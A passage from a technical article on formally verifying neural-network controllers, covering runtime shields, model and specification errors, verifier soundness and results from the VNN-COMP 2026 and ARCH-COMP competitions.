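2. Fit a linear program to the network's behaviour from the starting states in this region.
3. Search for an invariant. If the search fails, halve the radius of the region and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, store the program and its invariant. Use the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the stored invariants cover all starting states. If they don't, go back to step 1 with an uncovered state.

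The uncovered state serves as the counterexample, although the system may be safe from that state and only the proof is missing. For the two-variable Duffing oscillator, the method first found the program 0.39x − 1.41y, whose invariant didn't cover the starting state (2.249, 2). It then found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and together the two invariants covered every starting state. The finished controller uses the first program wherever its invariant holds and the second elsewhere. The method is sound but might never finish, because the regions can keep shrinking.

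During operation, the shield uses the equations to predict where the network's action would lead. The network acts if that state is in one of the invariants, and otherwise the program acts instead.

### Interventions and overhead

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks, running each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. "Overhead" is the running time the shield adds. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

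| Task | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
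| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented all the failures. Each task involved five million decisions, so 1,799 interventions amount to about 0.04% of them. The oscillator was an exception, as its shield intervened in almost 2% of decisions. Its network often kept the system near the edge of the unsafe region, and 74% of the interventions prevented an action that was actually unsafe. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program intervened several times in a row. Across all 15 tasks, the overhead ranged from 2.03% to 21.31%, and building the shield took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

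A more complex invariant can leave the network more freedom, but it takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving task, raising the maximum degree of the polynomials from 4 to 8 reduced the interventions from 128,851 to 123,671, while the overhead rose from 7% to 27%. This test had far more interventions than the main results even at the same degree, so the conditions were presumably different. For the platoon of eight cars, the search for an invariant of degree 8 didn't finish within two hours.

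Zhu and colleagues also changed the environment after training. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures by intervening 8,748 times. It took 581 seconds to build, whereas training a network of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the network failed 203 times, and the new shield intervened 108,320 times. A shield can therefore adapt an existing network to new conditions, but only if someone notices the change and describes it correctly in the model.

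A shield can fail if its model is incorrect. Suppose the sweeping robot is at 7 metres and the network proposes moving forward 0.8 metres. The shield predicts 7.8 and allows the move, but on a slippery floor the robot might slide to 8.1 and fall. Zhu and colleagues can include disturbances of limited size in the proof, but this helps only if the limits are right.

### How these approaches compare with readable controllers

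Zhu and colleagues proved safety over unlimited time for systems with up to 18 variables, the largest in this section with such a proof. The closed-loop results for neural networks described above involve between two and six variables. This comparison somewhat overstates shielding's advantage, since 16 of the oscillator's 18 variables belong to a filter that smooths a signal. Still, the platoon of eight cars has 16 variables that describe vehicles. Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that shielding has so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments, but the earlier tests by Zhu and colleagues include larger continuous ones.

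A simple controller can still be hard to verify. König and colleagues followed the cart-pole system step by step and could not prove any of their trees safe for 200 steps, although the system has only four variables. Zhu and colleagues used invariants to prove cart-pole programs safe without a time limit, though for a somewhat different specification. The proof method can therefore matter as much as the form of the controller. For the same reason, certificates for neural networks look more promising than reachability analysis over long runs.

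Shields and verified readable controllers both depend on a correct model, but a shield of this type also needs the model during operation, and it needs the full state to predict the next one. The controllers with memory that Hudák and colleagues extracted work with partial observations, so they could be used when the full state isn't available to this kind of shield.

Direct verification doesn't change the network, so a network that passes performs as well as before. A shielded network may perform worse than an unshielded one, but Zhu and colleagues compare it only with the program. In all 15 tasks, the program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network, needing from 3% more steps to 3.5 times as many. This gap probably overstates how much performance is lost by using a readable controller, because these programs were linear formulas designed to be safe rather than fast. The Python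 controllers of Ahmed and colleagues beat a neural policy in three of six Atari games.

The program in a shield also doesn't have to be readable. For a pendulum with a stricter safety limit, Zhu and colleagues obtained three one-line linear formulas, but the conditions that determine which formula applies are polynomials of degree 4 with 13 terms each. A solver can check these conditions, but a person would struggle to tell from them when the controller switches formulas.

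## How should a verification result be evaluated?

When researchers say they have verified a controller, they mean that a computer program found a formula to be true. The formula describes one version of the controller, a model of its environment, a set of starting states and usually a time limit. A mistake in any of these can make the result useless in practice, as with the sweeping robot whose shield didn't account for a slippery floor. The program that checked the formula may also have bugs.

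### Does the model match the real system?

In their ten-step proof for cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues replaced the true dynamics with a linear model, which they note is accurate as long as the pole stays close to upright. But the proof is supposed to establish that the pole stays there, so the reasoning is circular.

Bounding the error avoids this problem. For angles up to 0.1 radians, replacing sin θ with θ changes the value by at most 0.1³/6, or about 0.00017. The formula can include an unknown error of up to this size at every step. The solver then has to prove that, whatever the errors are, the pole stays safe and its angle never exceeds 0.1 radians. If it succeeds, the result also holds for the true sine. The other nonlinear terms in the cart-pole equations also need bounds.

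Time steps can cause a similar mismatch. In the model that dReach used for the parking policy, the car starts backing up exactly when it is 0.31 metres from the car in front, but the policy checks its switching conditions only once per time step. If it checks 20 times a second, a car moving at 2.4 metres per second covers 12 centimetres between checks, so it may be only 19 centimetres away when it starts backing up.

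Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark that tests whether a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would have to handle only one type of nonlinearity. A proof about this system applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

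To test a model, engineers can record the real system's states and actions and compare each new state with the model's prediction. Suppose a proof allows for disturbances of up to 5 centimetres per step. If a recorded state differs from the prediction by 8 centimetres, the proof doesn't apply to the real system. If no difference exceeds 5 centimetres, the recording supports the model, but only for the kinds of situations recorded.

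### Does the specification capture what people want?

Manganaris and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what it means for a system to behave "as desired". If their office robot's only rule were to stay out of a busy conference room, it could comply by never leaving its starting room. The parking proof has the same limitation, because it shows that the car doesn't hit its neighbours, which would also be true of a car that never moved.

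The requirement to visit the break room at least once is also weak, since a robot that first went there after ten years would satisfy it. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on continuously changing quantities, can add a deadline, such as "within 600 seconds". It also gives each run a score for how clearly the run satisfies or violates the requirement, so a robot that clears an obstacle by a metre scores higher than one that clears it by a millimetre.

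A specification can miss failures because of how the model represents time. In toy Pong, the player loses if the ball is at height 0 where there is no paddle. In a model that advances in whole steps, a ball at height 0.5 that falls 1.5 units per step moves to −1 without ever being at 0. Checking only for the losing condition could therefore miss a lost ball. Bastani and colleagues instead proved that the ball always comes back up, which a lost ball doesn't do.

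It is also easy to write a specification the wrong way round. Marzari and colleagues define a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a network violates the specification if some permitted input leads to an output in Y. In their example, a robot facing an obstacle must not drive forward, so Y should contain the outputs that rank "forward" highest. But their formula for Y describes the outputs that rank "left" or "right" above "forward". Their text makes the intended meaning clear, but a verifier checks only the formula, so it would reject a robot that turned away from the obstacle and approve one that drove into it.

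Finally, a claim of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically if A is never true. Suppose someone describing the sweeping robot mistyped its starting range as "at least 5 metres and at most 3". No position satisfies both conditions, so there are no runs to check. A solver would therefore confirm both that the robot never falls off the edge and that it always does.

Asking the solver for any run that meets the assumptions, safe or not, reveals this kind of mistake. Another check is to replace the controller with one known to be bad and see whether the verifier finds the failure. A third is to make the specification stricter until the proof fails. For the sweeping robot, the proof failed when the drop was moved from 8 metres to 7.5.

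### Which starting states and how much time?

In the ten-step cart-pole proof, the pole starts within about 3 degrees of upright. A step in the usual cart-pole simulator lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers a fifth of a second. The short duration matters because some of the trees König and colleagues tested were safe for that long but failed later in the episode.

Bastani and colleagues' stability proof has no time limit, but it concerns a different tree, which holds the cart in place instead of moving it to the right. Neither tree has both a safety proof and a stability proof.

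### Is the verifier correct?

Marzari and colleagues list the verifier nnenum as sound and NeuralSAT as both sound and complete. These labels describe the algorithms, but a program that implements a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers counted 58 incorrect results from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. The count includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, so an incorrect result is not necessarily a false proof. A third tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

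Rounding is another source of error. Many verification algorithms treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A network that adds these two numbers would therefore violate the property "the output is at most 0.3" when run, even though the property holds in exact arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

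Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this meant that one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then recomputed the network's output with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks. There were two ways for a counterexample to earn full points:

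- If the recomputed output violated the property exactly, the counterexample also counted against any tool that claimed to have proved the property.
- If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, it didn't count against other tools.

Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the reference software rounds its results too.

Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, but checking a claimed proof is much harder. When tools disagree, the competition requires the tool that reports a violation to provide a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, an answer of "proved" counts as correct, whether or not the tool has proved the property.

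SobolBox illustrates the problem. It samples many inputs, searches near the most promising inputs for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if every output it found is safe. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 verified properties. On one benchmark, it received credit for nine, more than any other tool.

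### Tests with known answers, and proofs that others can check

Two of the competition's benchmarks test whether verifiers are correct. The first, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 networks built from random logical formulas. For half of them, some assignment of true and false makes the formula true; for the other half, none does. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes

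ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up such units to test whether all the clauses hold, and a second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula can be true, which the designers know in advance.

The second, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods have trouble finding, so it can reveal false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed. The table shows the results of seven tools.

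| Tool | SAT ReLU: correct (of 100) | SAT ReLU: incorrect | SoundnessBench: correct (of 60) | SoundnessBench: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| n2v | 50 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

NeuralSAT made no mistakes on the first benchmark but eight on the second, so passing one such test is limited evidence that a verifier is correct. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main part of the competition was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed. The organisers may use known answers to settle disputes in future competitions.

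A more thorough solution is for verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. For the small network from the previous section, a proof that the robot's speed never exceeds 1.5 could have two cases: up to 1 metre from the obstacle, the speed equals the distance, and beyond that it is 1.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the speed stays within the limit in both, regardless of how the verifier found them. It can be a short program and use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. But a proof for a large network may have a huge number of cases, and checking the proof doesn't show whether the model and the specification are the right ones.

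VNN-COMP doesn't require such proofs yet, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. A simpler safeguard is to run the network on sampled inputs and check that the outputs stay within the bounds the verifier computed. The tool ACT does this but still had ten incorrect results.

### What the latest competitions measured

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026, which took place in July. The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran the tools themselves, on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, while a timeout or an "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The next table shows results from the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

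| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Solved | Proved | Counterexample found | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

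Vibecheck came second even though Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers. It had no incorrect results in the regular track. This is good evidence that the program works correctly, but here too a false proof would have been detected only if another tool had found a counterexample.

Most of the benchmarks concern images, text or other tasks without a closed loop. The long-established ACAS Xu benchmark is closer to control, since its 45 networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first studied the benchmark's properties, the checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. But each property concerns a single decision, so the results don't prove that two aircraft following the advice will avoid each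 other.

Two other benchmarks, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, do involve the closed loop. In cersyve, each network combines a controller, the dynamics of a system with two to six state variables, and a learned safety certificate. The verifier must check the certificate for every state in a bounded region. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any property.

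ARCH-COMP, a competition for continuous and hybrid systems, has a separate category for closed loops with neural networks. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, the network in such a system acts as a feedback controller, and differential equations or a hybrid automaton usually describe the system it controls. The 2025 edition was much smaller than VNN-COMP, with five tools and 12 benchmarks.

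The results of the latest edition appeared in July 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it as a friendly competition. They include developers of α,β-CROWN, CORA and NNV, so much of the expertise behind the closed-loop results comes from the same groups as in VNN-COMP. A closed-loop result covers more than a single decision but depends on more assumptions, because someone has to choose the equations, the starting states and usually a time limit.

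### How performance figures can mislead

The number of solved instances counts both proofs and counterexamples. On a traffic-sign recognition benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 instances, but all 36 were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the networks robust. Large benchmarks can also dominate the total. One sentence-classification benchmark contained 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, almost a third. The rescaled score avoids this by giving every benchmark the same weight.

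The share of instances a verifier solves also depends on how the benchmark's designers select them. For one benchmark, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it solved 95% of them. He then chose 60 properties for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of these, although the networks were the same.

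SuperSimple, which Kaulen designed as a basic tool for comparison, solved 46% of the regular track. It searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It still solved 99% of a malware detection benchmark, so a high score there is little evidence of a more advanced verifier's ability.

A timeout doesn't mean that a controller is unsafe, because the time limit may just have been too short or the tool's settings poor. Many participants tune their tools for each benchmark. The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how it is written. For example, the Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute exactly the same outputs but take longer to verify.

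Run times usually leave out human work. Z3 took under five seconds to check the toy Pong tree, but Bastani and colleagues first had to find a suitable invariant and then work out two repairs by hand.

Network size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. The LSNC-ReLU network has 275 parameters, yet only two tools could prove anything about it.

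The share of the state space that a proof covers can also be misleading. In the cart-pole stability test, enumerating states verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the one from sum-of-squares optimisation. With four state variables, this is equivalent to a region about 1/5,600 as wide in each direction, which is still a huge difference but much smaller than the volume ratio suggests. Volume also weights all states equally, so a proof that covers 99% of the volume may miss the states that the system visits most often.

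A verifier's reported error rate includes only the errors that someone detected. α,β-CROWN's rate of one incorrect result in 3,373 may therefore be too low, because most benchmarks have no known answers to check its results against.

### Is the deployed controller the one that was verified?

Researchers sometimes simplify a system so that a verifier can process it. One VNN-COMP benchmark is based on a database component in which one network chooses which of several others answers a query. Many verifiers can't handle this kind of choice, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to do the same job. A proof about the new network doesn't apply to the original component. Likewise, the exact values Hudák and colleagues report don't apply to the recurrent networks they started from.

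Smaller changes matter too. Developers often round a network's weights to make it run faster on a small chip, and the rounded network is a different function. The safest approach is to verify the final version and compare checksums to confirm that the same file is on the robot. If that isn't possible, engineers can at least run both versions on recorded observations and check whether their actions differ.

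Editing a controller by hand also invalidates its proof. Inala and colleagues made two edited versions of their parking policy, one with both distance thresholds lowered to 0.1 metres for speed and one with both raised to 0.5 metres for safety. The original proof covers neither version, and they reported a new proof only for the 0.5-metre one.

The faster version could well be unsafe. With 20 checks a second, the car can travel further between checks than the 10 centimetres the new threshold leaves, so it could hit the car in front before the policy could reverse.

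In the more cautious version, each full leg between the parked cars is 36 centimetres shorter, so the car may need more legs to get out, and in a narrow gap it may never get out. The proof covers at most seven modes, so the car may complete its exit within that limit from fewer starting states than before. Someone who makes this edit therefore has to test again whether the car reaches the lane, even though the safety proof succeeded.

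People can easily edit a readable controller, but an edit can invalidate its proof. If verification is fast, they can repeat it after every edit, just as programmers rerun automated tests. Bastani and colleagues reran verification after each of their two repairs to toy Pong. Retraining a neural network also requires a new proof, because it can change all the weights at once.

### Four results compared

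The table applies these questions to four results from earlier sections. For cart-pole, it shows the safety proof. Lexpop is Hudák and colleagues' system for extracting controllers with a small memory.

| | Toy Pong | Cart-pole | Parking | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact rules of a simplified game | Linear approximation | Equations of motion, with exact sensing and instant mode changes | A known finite POMDP, or a finite set of them |
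| Property | The player never loses | The pole stays within a set angle | The car hits neither neighbour | The average reward or the probability of success |
| Starting states | Ball in the top half, vertical speed from 1 to 2 | All four variables within 0.05 of zero | A given set of starting states | One initial state |
| Time covered | Unlimited | 10 of 200 steps | Up to seven modes | Unlimited |
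| Verifier | Z3 | Z3 | dReach | Storm, with PAYNT for sets |
| Controller covered | The repaired tree | A three-node tree | The original policy and the version with 0.5-metre thresholds | The extracted controller, not the network |
| Main gap | Atari Pong has different rules and an opponent | The remaining 190 steps and the true dynamics | Runs that need more modes | Differences between the model and the real system |

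The toy Pong proof leaves the fewest questions open about the system it describes, but that system is a simplified game.

"Verified" means something different for Lexpop than for the other three. Storm calculates how well a controller performs, but the user still has to decide whether that is good enough. A user who required a success probability of at least 0.9 would accept the controller for intercept-16, which reaches 0.99, and reject the one for the drone task, which reaches 0.58.
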